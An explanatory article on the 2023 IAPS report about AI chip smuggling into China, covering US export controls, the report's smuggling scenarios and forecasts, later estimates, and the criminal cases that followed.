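# The 2023 IAPS Report on AI Chip Smuggling into China

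## The report and the export controls it examined

On 4 October 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023). A year earlier, the US government had stopped companies from selling the best AI chips to China without permission. AI chips here are the data-centre processors that companies use to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and not gaming cards. Grunewald and Aird examined how smugglers might get the controlled chips into China, how many might arrive, how far this could undermine the controls, and what the United States could do about it.

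### The controls of October 2022

The United States restricts sensitive exports mainly through licence requirements, which oblige sellers to apply for permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces these controls. Whether officials grant a licence depends largely on the review policy. Under a "presumption of approval" they grant it unless they find a reason not to, and under a "presumption of denial" they refuse it by default.

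The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new chip controls on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a product category for high-performance chips, numbered 3A090, and another for computers that contain them. Anyone sending either to China needed a licence, and most applications would face a presumption of denial. The requirement also covers reexports, meaning shipments of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another, so a trader in Singapore needs permission from BIS to send an A100 to Shenzhen.

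A chip fell into category 3A090 only if it met two thresholds. Its interconnect, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, had to total at least 600 gigabytes per second across all inputs and outputs. The number of operations it could perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, also had to be at least 4,800 trillion (4.8 × 10¹⁵). Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800 trillion (600 trillion × 8), and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

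Arithmetic speed and the speed of data transfer between chips both matter for training large models. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, so fast arithmetic helps less if the chips have to wait for data from one another.

The A100, from 2020, and the H100, from 2022, met both criteria. A chip that missed either one was not covered, so Nvidia slowed the links on the two chips, left the rest of the design unchanged, and offered the modified versions to Chinese customers as the A800 and H800. Grunewald and Aird thought that neither performed much worse than its original.

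The authors expected the gap between the chips Chinese buyers could legally get and the best chips to grow, because the thresholds were fixed while chips sold elsewhere kept improving. They cited an estimate by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles about every two years. Each new generation would leave Chinese buyers further behind and raise the reward for smuggling. The 2022 rule weakened this argument because BIS had set no limit on arithmetic speed for chips with slow enough links, so a version made for China could keep pace in raw speed and fall behind only in interconnect. The authors acknowledged that they did not know how large the gap was or how quickly it would widen.

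The authors gave two further reasons why the incentive to smuggle was strong. Chinese demand for AI chips was enormous, and they thought Chinese manufacturers would probably trail the state of the art by a generation or more for the next decade.

### Authors, questions and definitions

Erich Grunewald, then an associate researcher at IAPS, did most of the research and writing, with guidance from Michael Aird, the institute's acting co-director. Grunewald had previously worked as a software engineer, according to the author's note in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which he wrote with Tim Fist. Fist works with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He also contributed to the 2023 proposals, which come from a memo that he and Grunewald had circulated privately among policymakers.

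The study has four questions:

1. What do BIS and other agencies already do to detect and prevent smuggling?
2. How feasible is it for China to obtain more than 25,000 controlled, cutting-edge chips?
3. Will China-linked actors try to smuggle on a large scale?
4. What could US policymakers do to stop or slow them?

The report defines "China-linked actors" as people or groups with ties to the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, including those whom the state only tacitly endorses. It considers the feasibility of smuggling separately from intent. Its forecasts for 2025 assume that such actors aim for large-scale smuggling and that the United States adds neither enforcement resources nor new countermeasures. Grunewald and Aird note that these assumptions produce higher numbers than their unconditional best guess would. They justify assuming no new countermeasures by arguing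 that a forecast that counted on such measures would make them look unnecessary.

In the study, smuggling means physically bringing controlled chips into China, including Hong Kong and Macao. The chips can travel bare or inside servers. The authors expected most to travel inside servers, which are ready for use in a data centre and already contain the interconnect parts that were also scarce in 2023.

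The definition leaves out two ways a Chinese company could use H100s without bringing them into China. It could rent computing time from a cloud provider, or it could buy chips for its own data centre abroad. In the authors' example, Alibaba could install any number of H100s in Indonesia and train models on them from China, which was legal in October 2023. Even a perfect count of smuggled chips would therefore not show how much computing power Chinese labs have. The authors thought cloud access weakens the motive to smuggle but doubted that it would eliminate that motive, since a provider can cut off a customer overnight and charges a margin.

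Chips that entered China before the controls do not count as smuggled either. One estimate from May 2023 was that China had 40,000 to 50,000 A100s, and another was that it had 200,000. Chinese buyers had imported most of them legally.

The report defines "large-scale" smuggling as more than 25,000 chips a year from Nvidia's two latest generations, which in 2023 meant the A100 and H100. It calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary, though the number was chosen with the size of a leading lab's computing cluster in mind. OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100s to train GPT-4, by one outside estimate. Meta began building a cluster of 16,000 A100s in 2022, and the start-up Inflection was planning one of 22,000 H100s in July 2023. According to the report, smuggling 25,000 current chips every year could sustain at least one Chinese AI lab for about the next five years.

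The threshold is a number of chips, so 25,000 A100s count the same as 25,000 of the newer, faster H100s. How much it matters also depends on how many chips China can buy legally, which in 2023 was a large number. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2023 and 2024. Grunewald and Aird estimated that this meant roughly 500,000 A800s, or perhaps as few as 200,000 chips if much of the money went on H800s. Even at the low estimate, 25,000 smuggled chips a year would have added only about a quarter to these four companies' annual legal supply.

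### The safety argument

BIS justified the 2022 controls by citing China's military modernisation, its weapons programmes and its surveillance of its own citizens. Grunewald and Aird add an AI safety concern. If smugglers could equip a frontier lab in China, Western AI regulation might not cover every frontier system, though the authors note that the lab would still be subject to Chinese regulation.

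The report also considers buyers outside China. US rules keep the same chips from Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, and the report raises the concern that a rogue state or a dangerous non-state group might one day develop AI systems with bioengineering, chemical or hacking capabilities. Such a group might need relatively few chips if it bought or stole an existing model and trained it further. Measures against smuggling into China could help keep chips from these actors too.

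This second argument fits awkwardly with a study built around a threshold of 25,000 chips, because a group that needs only a few would fall far below it. The report recognised this problem and said that if a handful of chips ever suffices for a dangerous model, governments may have to track every AI chip closely, perhaps through features built into the hardware. It also conceded that controlling AI through its chips might be hopeless by then.

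### Evidence and limits

Hardly any public data on AI chip smuggling existed in 2023, so the authors relied largely on indirect evidence. They used BIS's reports to Congress and its budget requests to study enforcement, and Nvidia's regulatory filings to outline how the chips travel from factory to customer.

The IAPS report compared trade statistics, container traffic, counts of data centres and lists of authorised chip distributors to judge which countries smugglers might route chips through to reach China. None of these sources tracks trade in AI chips specifically. The report had no import figures for AI chips, so it used a country's total electronics imports as one sign of how much demand to expect there. It also lacked figures for electronics exports to China and used exports to Hong Kong instead.

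Journalists supplied the most direct evidence of smuggling. In June 2023 Reuters reported that vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China could easily obtain small numbers of A100s, most of them smuggled. A video on the Chinese platform Bilibili showed someone who appeared to have four H100s, a model that Nvidia had never been able to sell legally in China. The authors guessed from such evidence that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023.

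The report's account of how the market works draws on interviews with people including export enforcement experts, a former employee of an AI chip company and a person who had helped to place a large order with Nvidia. Most of them are unnamed, so readers cannot check what they said.

Where they lacked evidence, the authors used their own judgement and usually said so. In their table of possible transit countries, they marked their assessments of how easily smugglers could buy chips and ship them onward as "roughly guessed". They also say that they based their assumptions about smugglers' costs mostly on intuition.

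Grunewald and Aird list several limits of their report. They did not know how thoroughly Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips vet their customers, which heavily affects a smuggler's chances. They concentrated on routes through a single third country and left out front companies inside the United States because they thought American customs officers and chipmakers would be more likely to catch them. Their explicit calculations cover only Nvidia's chips. They also left out the internal politics of the Chinese party-state, which could determine whether anyone attempts large-scale smuggling.

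They also warned that the situation was changing fast. They thought that more research at that point would not change their conclusions much, but that new events could, such as a change to the chip controls.

### The revision of October 2023

That change came within three weeks. On 25 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and the rule took effect on 17 November. BIS dropped the interconnect test and kept the licence requirement for the whole of China, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) explained. A score of 4,800 on the arithmetic test, renamed "total processing performance", was enough on its own to bring a data-centre chip under the strictest controls.

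The A800 and H800 had the same processing performance as the A100 and H100, so their slower chip-to-chip links no longer exempted them from the controls. Because license applications for China faced a presumption of denial, losing the exemption ended ordinary legal sales of both chips there.

BIS explained that it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 thresholds offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Grunewald and Aird had reached a similar conclusion about the A800 and H800. The agency also wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into an equally powerful system, so it added a test of performance density, which relates a chip's score to its area. A data-centre chip scoring only 1,600 now fell under the strictest controls if its density reached 5.92. Under a lighter procedure, exporters of some weaker data-centre chips may ship to China if they notify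 BIS and officials raise no objection within 25 days. The rule also extended licence requirements to a number of other countries.

The loss of the A800 and H800 mattered most for the study. Grunewald and Aird had guessed that almost nobody would have bothered to smuggle A100s and H100s in 2023 if Chinese buyers could get enough of these two chips. They did not expect large-scale smuggling until Nvidia's next generation, in 2024 or 2025, widened the gap between legal and illegal chips. BIS widened it sooner by restricting the A800 and H800. The new thresholds were also fixed, and because they now limited processing performance directly, Grunewald and Aird's argument about a growing gap applied more strongly than it had under the rule they analysed. Chinese buyers still had some legal supply, because Nvidia went on to export a weaker chip, the H20, to China until the US government restricted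 it in April 2025 (CNAS, 2025).

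## Estimates of how many chips are smuggled

Grunewald and Aird guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips would reach China in 2023, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000. (They were 95% confident that the true number lay in this range, given their assumptions.) They had little evidence, since neither the Reuters report nor the Bilibili video gave a total. In a shorter companion paper published on 24 October 2023, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, Fist and Grunewald gave nearly the same estimate of probably hundreds of chips and plausibly the low thousands. They thought independent traders were responsible for more of this smuggling than state-backed networks were.

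The forecast for 2025 is conditional on a determined smuggling effort and no new US countermeasures. The authors chose 2025 partly because a large operation would take time to set up. They also expected the shortage of Nvidia chips to ease by then. In 2023, even a well-organised network might not have found enough chips to buy.

The 2023 IAPS report describes two smuggling scenarios and assumes that both are already under way on 1 January 2025. It judges that each would have a better than even chance of succeeding if China-linked actors tried it.

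### The shell-company scenario

In this scenario, smugglers register shell companies in several third countries, and each company buys a few chips from a local distributor. A company might pose as an AI start-up, a trading firm or a biotech company. Each distributor sells only a few chips to any one customer, so nobody has much reason to be suspicious. The smugglers then relabel the chips as goods not subject to export controls and send them to a trading company in China, most likely by air.

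Grunewald and Aird considered ten countries the most likely smuggling routes. Six are in Southeast Asia (Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines), and the others are Taiwan, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Nvidia's website listed 21 distributors in these countries. The other inputs to their estimate are mostly guesses.

| Input | Central value | 95% interval |
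|---|---|---|
| Distributors in the ten countries in 2023 | 21 | none given |
| Growth in distributors by 2025 | 1.7 times | 1 to 3 times |
| Chance that a distributor is supplying shell companies at a given time | 60% | none given |
| Shell companies per distributor | 3 | 0.3 to 35 |
| Chips per shell company per year | 100 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Chips lost on the way | 2% | 0.1% to 12% |

The authors assumed small purchases because distributors seldom hold large stocks. They were unsure how many AI chip customers a distributor typically has, so their estimate of the number of shell companies spans a wide range. They assumed low losses because customs officers inspect only about one shipping container in ten and are not trained to tell controlled chips from uncontrolled ones.

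Multiplying the central values gives about 6,300 chips:

21 × 1.7 × 0.6 × 3 × 100 × 0.98 ≈ 6,300

The published median is 1,500 smuggled chips, with a 95% interval of 10 to 190,000 and a 13% chance of more than 25,000. If each uncertain input follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the inputs give a median of about 6,000, roughly four times the published one. Grunewald and Aird do not explain this difference. The same inputs give a 95% interval of about 220 to 180,000. Its top nearly matches the published figure, but its bottom is about twenty times higher than the published one.

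### The cloud-front scenario

In this scenario, smugglers run a few real cloud companies in countries such as Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Vietnam. These companies rent space in a data centre, serve some customers, and order servers in bulk from Nvidia or from manufacturers that use its chips. They then send most of the chips to China.

The IAPS report assumed about two such fronts operating at a time (0.4 to 14), each buying 8,000 chips a year (1,000 to 60,000). According to the report, more than about ten fronts would attract attention, since the companies might share code or all decline help with installation. Orders also had to stay well below 100,000 chips to keep out of the news.

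Each front would divert 80% of its chips (40% to 99%). It has to keep some, because a data centre that draws little power and never asks for repairs looks odd. If sellers were watching for such signs, the authors thought a front would have to keep at least half. With the same 2% loss in transit, the sum is:

2 × 8,000 × 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 12,500

This is close to the published median of 14,000, and rounding probably explains the difference. The geometric mean of the range from 0.4 to 14 is about 2.4 fronts, rather than 2, which would give about 15,000 chips. The published 95% interval is 900 to 210,000 chips, with a 33% chance that the number exceeds 25,000.

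A reviewer of the report suggested that smugglers might struggle to find competent executives willing to run such a company. The authors left this out of the calculation because they doubted it would be a serious bottleneck. They also thought both scenarios might be underestimates if smugglers could manage routes through multiple third countries.

### The overall forecast

Grunewald and Aird based their overall forecast on judgement rather than calculating it directly from the two scenarios. They judged that smugglers could bring in between 150 and 200,000 cutting-edge chips in 2025, and fitted a lognormal curve to that 95% interval. They allowed for chips from makers other than Nvidia and for smugglers who used both methods or neither. They also took into account their general sense that smuggling on this scale is harder than it looks from afar.

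The published figures can be calculated from the curve. Its median is the square root of 150 × 200,000, or about 5,500 chips. The interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, and the natural logarithm of 200,000 ÷ 150 is about 7.2, so one standard deviation is about 1.84 on the log scale. The threshold of 25,000 chips is 0.83 standard deviations above the median. About 20% of a bell curve lies above that point, which gives the report's one-in-five chance of large-scale smuggling.

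The curve is so skewed that its mean is almost 30,000 chips, which is above the threshold, so the 5,500 figure alone makes the forecast look more reassuring than it was. The report puts the top of the interval at about 4% of Nvidia's output, based on a rough guess that the company would make 5 million of its two latest generations of AI chips in 2025.

Grunewald and Aird knew of one earlier estimate, by a researcher named Pollack, who had multiplied Nvidia's yearly output of A100s by the share that smugglers might divert and arrived at about 50 chips a year (0 to 40,000). Pollack thought there was a considerable chance that no chips were being smuggled. Grunewald and Aird thought the Reuters report had ruled that out, so they raised the bottom of the range to 10 and gave a new median of 2,000, with a 4% chance of more than 25,000. A lognormal distribution over that range gives the same 4%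 chance, but its median is about 630.

In their companion paper, Fist and Grunewald were somewhat bolder. They expected that smugglers would manage to smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried, though their simulation results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. They asked readers to treat these numbers mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was plausible.

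### What smuggling would cost

The report also estimates how much smuggling would add to the price of a chip. In the shell-company scenario, it adds $4,700, which is 47% of the price of a $10,000 A100 or 14% of the price of a $35,000 H100. A cloud front costs about $2.4 million a year to run, but it moves so many chips that it adds only $580 to each, or 5.7% for an A100 and 1.6% for an H100. These figures are very uncertain, and the interval for an A100 smuggled through a shell company runs from 0.9% to 3,900%.

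These costs include no profit for the smuggler, which the authors thought realistic only if the Chinese state ran the operation. Buyers on the open market paid more. The A100 price that Reuters found in 2023 was 91% above normal retail, though the general shortage of chips probably explains most of that markup. DigiTimes reported that in mid-2025 Chinese vendors were asking 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) for a server rack with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, about 50% above the standard price.

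Grunewald and Aird concluded that the added cost would probably not deter smugglers much. DigiTimes still described demand in 2025 as robust, even at the higher market price, which fits that conclusion.

### Later estimates

In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. They estimated that these chips provided about 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year, though the share could have been from 1% to 40%.

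Part of the report's evidence came from Chinese websites. A search of Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao for H100s and H200s found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for those offering servers and 400 for those offering cards. Applied to every listing, these averages imply about 100,000 chips. The report called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings were likely fake, and the biggest deals would not appear on such sites.

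The estimate of 140,000 came from a model that multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported about 70 sellers in July 2024, so the authors used a range of 38 to 150 and assumed that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month, give 117,000 chips a year. The authors also included a one-in-five chance that cloud fronts were operating, with between one and ten fronts buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips each.

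The estimate depends heavily on sales per vendor, its weakest input. The IAPS report's tally of press accounts suggested an average of only about 200 chips per vendor a year, which would reduce the total for 75 vendors to 15,000. The report set the range much higher because journalists had found single transactions of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the press might have missed larger operations. It acknowledged that journalists are also more likely to hear about large orders than small ones.

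Two more estimates followed in 2026. Both convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by that of an H100, so one B200 counts as about 2.5. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria started from the estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 and simulated smuggling in 2025. The median result was 312,000 H100-equivalents, or about 216,000 chips. It had been 240,000 H100-equivalents before news broke of the alleged diversion of servers made by the US company Supermicro, which raised it by 30%.

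*Diversion and resale* (2026), published on 29 April by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the total in two ways. To estimate diversion, the researchers listed alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted the list for allegations that might be false or overstated, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators and journalists had found only about a quarter of all diversion. They based that fraction partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Allegations involving Supermicro servers and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed make up almost nine-tenths of the list's computing capacity, so the result depends heavily on two unproven cases.

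To estimate smuggling from resales, the Epoch AI researchers multiplied the number of vendors inside China by sales per vendor, as Grunewald and Fist had done. They allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US government had restricted the H20 and the *Financial Times* found more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips on sale. They also assumed that about 18% of smuggled chips never pass through a vendor.

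The diversion method gave an estimate of about 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, and the resale method gave about 700,000. The combined estimate had a median of 660,000 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the computing capacity in China.

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria built on Grunewald and Fist's total for the ChinaTalk estimate. The Epoch AI researchers reused Grunewald and Fist's vendor counts for 2024 and their range of sales per vendor, and thanked all three for feedback. If Grunewald and Fist set sales per vendor too high, ChinaTalk's figure and half of Epoch AI's have the same error. Only the half of Epoch AI's estimate that deals with diversion rests mainly on other evidence.

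Researchers can document far fewer shipments individually. The non-profit research group C4ADS (2026) used trade records to trace 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. At the average price of those purchases, about $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would contain about 440 chips. C4ADS thought its findings almost certainly understated the true volume and gave no total.

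### How the forecast compares

Grunewald and Aird forecast a number of chips, so a fair comparison counts chips, not H100-equivalents. The ChinaTalk figures below and the interval for Grunewald and Fist come from Epoch AI's comparison of the three models.

| Estimate | Year covered | Median number of chips | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, conditional forecast | 2025 | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 (95%) |
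| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 (90%) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 (90%) |

Epoch AI's median for 2025 is about fifty times the 2023 forecast and lies above the forecast's 95% interval. The low end of Epoch AI's range, 110,000 chips, falls inside that interval, but the 2023 curve gave only about a 5% chance of exceeding it. Grunewald and Aird thought large-scale smuggling had a one-in-five chance of succeeding in 2025 if China-linked actors attempted it. Smuggling on that scale had probably begun by 2024.

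The forecast's conditions pushed its numbers up, so they do not explain why it was so low. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist recalled that their companion paper had given a 50% chance of more than 12,500 chips being smuggled in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. They wrote that such an effort was now under way, and put the likely number for that year at 100,000 or more.

Changes in the market explain some of the gap. When BIS restricted the A800 and H800 in October 2023, Chinese companies lost their best legal alternatives. According to Grunewald and Fist, by 2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as fast for training as the best chip Chinese companies could legally import. This made smuggling more attractive, but the forecast already assumed that people would attempt it on a large scale. The stronger incentive explains the gap only to the extent that it led to more smugglers or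 larger operations than the forecast assumed.

The H20 restriction of April 2025 probably contributed to the rise between 2024 and 2025, but it came too late to explain the estimates for 2024, which were already at least 25 times the forecast for 2025. Growth in Nvidia's production does not fully explain the difference either. The median forecast was about 0.1% of the output that Grunewald and Aird expected for 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly 3% of the world's total AI computing capacity.

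The 2023 and 2025 models differ most in how many chips each smuggler handles. The inputs to the 2023 shell-company scenario imply about 64 companies buying chips at any one time (21 × 1.7 × 0.6 × 3), close to the 75 vendors at the middle of Grunewald and Fist's 2025 range. But each vendor sells about 1,600 chips a year, compared with the 100 that each shell company buys. Vendors and shell companies are not quite equivalent, since one vendor may buy through several shell companies. Still, single orders of 2,000 chips or more are well above the 1,000 a year that Grunewald and Aird set as the upper end for a shell company.

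## Evidence on how well the controls were enforced

In their 2023 forecasts, Grunewald and Aird assumed that US enforcement would stay roughly the same. They thought that level would not stop a determined smuggling effort, mainly because BIS had too few people. They knew of no US enforcement activity aimed specifically at AI chip smuggling.

### Enforcement capacity in 2023

BIS had about 550 full-time staff in 2023. About 240 of them worked on enforcement, including 150 to 200 special agents, who investigate suspected violations. BIS analysts often had outdated tools, and the agency was spending much of its time on the controls on Russia.

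Nine export control officers worked abroad. They carried out end-use checks, examining buyers before BIS granted a licence or inspecting goods after shipment. Three of the nine were in Beijing and Hong Kong. The officer in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, so one person was responsible for six of the ten countries that the authors considered the most likely smuggling routes.

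In 2021 BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks in 49 countries, covering all kinds of controlled goods. About 90% took place after shipment, and the rest were part of the review of licence applications. Nvidia needed no licence to sell A100s or H100s in Southeast Asia in 2023, so an inspector would normally see those chips only after the buyer had received them, if at all.

Criminal cases against violators also take years, while smugglers can register a new company in days. Some cases fail because a foreign government will not cooperate. An enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that US agencies often do little to help with each other's cases. Both authors expected better cooperation on AI chips because they thought the White House would see large-scale smuggling as strategically important.

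BIS secured convictions of 50 people and companies in 2021, but that figure covers all controlled exports and does not show how many violators were not caught. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, an interagency group set up in February 2023, had brought charges against at least four people by that August. As far as the authors could tell, none of the charges concerned AI chips. They suggested that there might have been little AI chip smuggling to find, but there would also have been no such charges if nobody was looking for it.

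The mismatch remained in 2025. CNAS estimated that the profits from just three smuggling cases reported in 2024 exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget.

### The criminal cases

The first conviction for diverting AI chips came two years after the IAPS report. Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to mainland China, Hong Kong and elsewhere. More than $50 million from China helped fund the scheme. The US attorney in the case called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets", according to the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025).

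According to court papers described by The Wire China, Hsu placed a single order with the computer maker Lenovo for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. The order came to $55.6 million, or about $23,000 a chip. At that price, $160 million would buy about 6,900 chips.

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged one of the company's founders, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The servers allegedly travelled through Taiwan to that company, which repackaged them and sent them on to China.

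The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but it does not say that every server the company bought ended up there.

DigiTimes's 2025 prices imply that a B200 in a server normally cost about $35,000 to $41,000. At those prices, $2.5 billion would buy 61,000 to 71,000 chips, and the spring 2025 shipments alone would have contained at least 12,000. If more than about four-fifths of the servers reached China, this one buyer exceeded the IAPS report's threshold of 25,000 chips a year.

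Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

Another large case became public in October 2026, when the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses Lui of using false paperwork and third countries to send servers to China. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the alleged conduct to 2023 and 2024.

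A much smaller case involves Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa. Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025, according to MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Maryland agency's copy of the Justice Department announcement. Prosecutors allege that Janford, which had never completed a property deal, bought chips for customers in China and that 400 A100s reached China. In March 2026, prosecutors also charged three people with seeking chips from a California hardware company to ship through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

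Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China.

| Case | Conduct | Charges | Quantity | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | About October 2023 to 2025 | March 2026 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
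| Greg Lui | 2023 to 2024 | October 2026 | More than $300 million | Alleged |
| Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | Pleas in October 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | Company and owner convicted, two others charged |
| Janford Realtor | September 2023 to November 2025 | November 2025 | 400 A100s | Alleged |
| Thailand route | Not given | March 2026 | "Millions of dollars' worth" sought | Alleged |
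| Taiwanese case | Not given | August 2026 | 130 servers, 74 allegedly in China | Alleged |

Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, added up the first four cases. The sum comes to $974 million only if the Supermicro case is counted as $510 million rather than the full $2.5 billion.

Prosecutions like these are good evidence of the routes smugglers used and how long cases took. They cannot show what share of smuggling goes undetected, because that requires a separate count of the total. Epoch AI describes its larger list of alleged diversions as neither an upper nor a lower bound on actual smuggling, partly because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Some may fail, and EconoTimes reports that a judge in one of the US cases has already excluded key evidence.

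### How long smugglers escaped notice

Grunewald and Aird predicted that enforcement would not significantly impede the shell-company scenario, because each purchase would be small and smugglers could replace any company that BIS closed down. Hao Global did not last long. Hsu was arrested in May 2025, about seven months after the company's illegal exports began in October 2024. But Hao Global was in Texas, where US agents can make arrests, and it ordered far more chips at once than the scenario assumed.

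The scenario's shell companies operate abroad and buy little, which makes them harder to find. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced fit that description better. They averaged about $270,000 each in value, and none of the US prosecutions above concerns a trade of that size run entirely from abroad. This is consistent with the prediction, but 50 shipments are too few to confirm it.

The authors thought smugglers in the cloud-front scenario could mostly avoid detection. BIS could not thoroughly investigate most cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, and an inspector who did visit would find a working data centre with real customers. An export enforcement expert told them that such an operation could go unnoticed for years.

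The alleged Supermicro scheme resembles this scenario in that a single buyer in Southeast Asia placed bulk orders, though prosecutors do not say the buyer was a cloud company. The scheme began around October 2023, nearly two and a half years before the charges. It probably went unnoticed for less time than that, because investigators may have suspected it well before they filed charges. The earliest inspection the Justice Department describes is Supermicro's own audit in August 2025, some 22 months after the scheme began.

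In that audit, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, but prosecutors allege that the team was looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. The defendants allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Since most of BIS's end-use checks take place after shipment, the case casts doubt on how much smuggling they would catch even if BIS did more of them.

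Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, may be a closer match. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, which had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. Epoch AI still treated the allegations as unproven in April 2026. Remote use of the chips by Chinese customers would not, on its own, count as smuggling.

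"AI Chip Smuggling into China" also gave a 70% chance that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of its start. Later estimates put that start in 2024 or earlier. The *Wall Street Journal* was reporting on the trade by July 2024, and Hsu's arrest shows that US agencies were pursuing AI chip smugglers by May 2025. BIS therefore probably suspected large-scale smuggling within a year, although it has not said when it first did.

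Grunewald and Aird expected that suspicion of smuggling would lead BIS and other agencies to commit substantial resources, at least to finding out how big the problem was. Whatever resources the agencies had committed by the spring of 2025 were not enough to stop the alleged shipment of half a billion dollars' worth of servers in about three weeks.

### The countries on the route

The 2023 IAPS report chose its ten likely third countries by assessing how easily smugglers could buy chips in each one and ship them on. The main factor for buying was local demand, because a large order from a country with little AI industry would look odd. The rule of law, relations with China and the number of Chinese speakers also counted. The main factors for shipping were busy ports and airports and a large electronics trade with China, because an extra shipment would attract little attention there. Only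 Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam were rated clearly feasible for both.

The list has held up well. The third countries that prosecutors name are Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and C4ADS's trade records add Vietnam and India. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which are all on the list, and to Brazil, which the IAPS report rated only "maybe" for both buying and shipping.

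The prediction was fairly safe because the list included most of Southeast Asia's larger economies. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and the Philippines do not appear as routes in any of the cases. Smugglers may have avoided them, or investigators may not have found the smuggling there.

### Companies inside the United States

Grunewald and Aird left front companies in the United States out of their estimates because they considered them a less promising path for smuggling. They expected more of customs officers and chipmakers there, and thought BIS was better placed to investigate deals between US companies.

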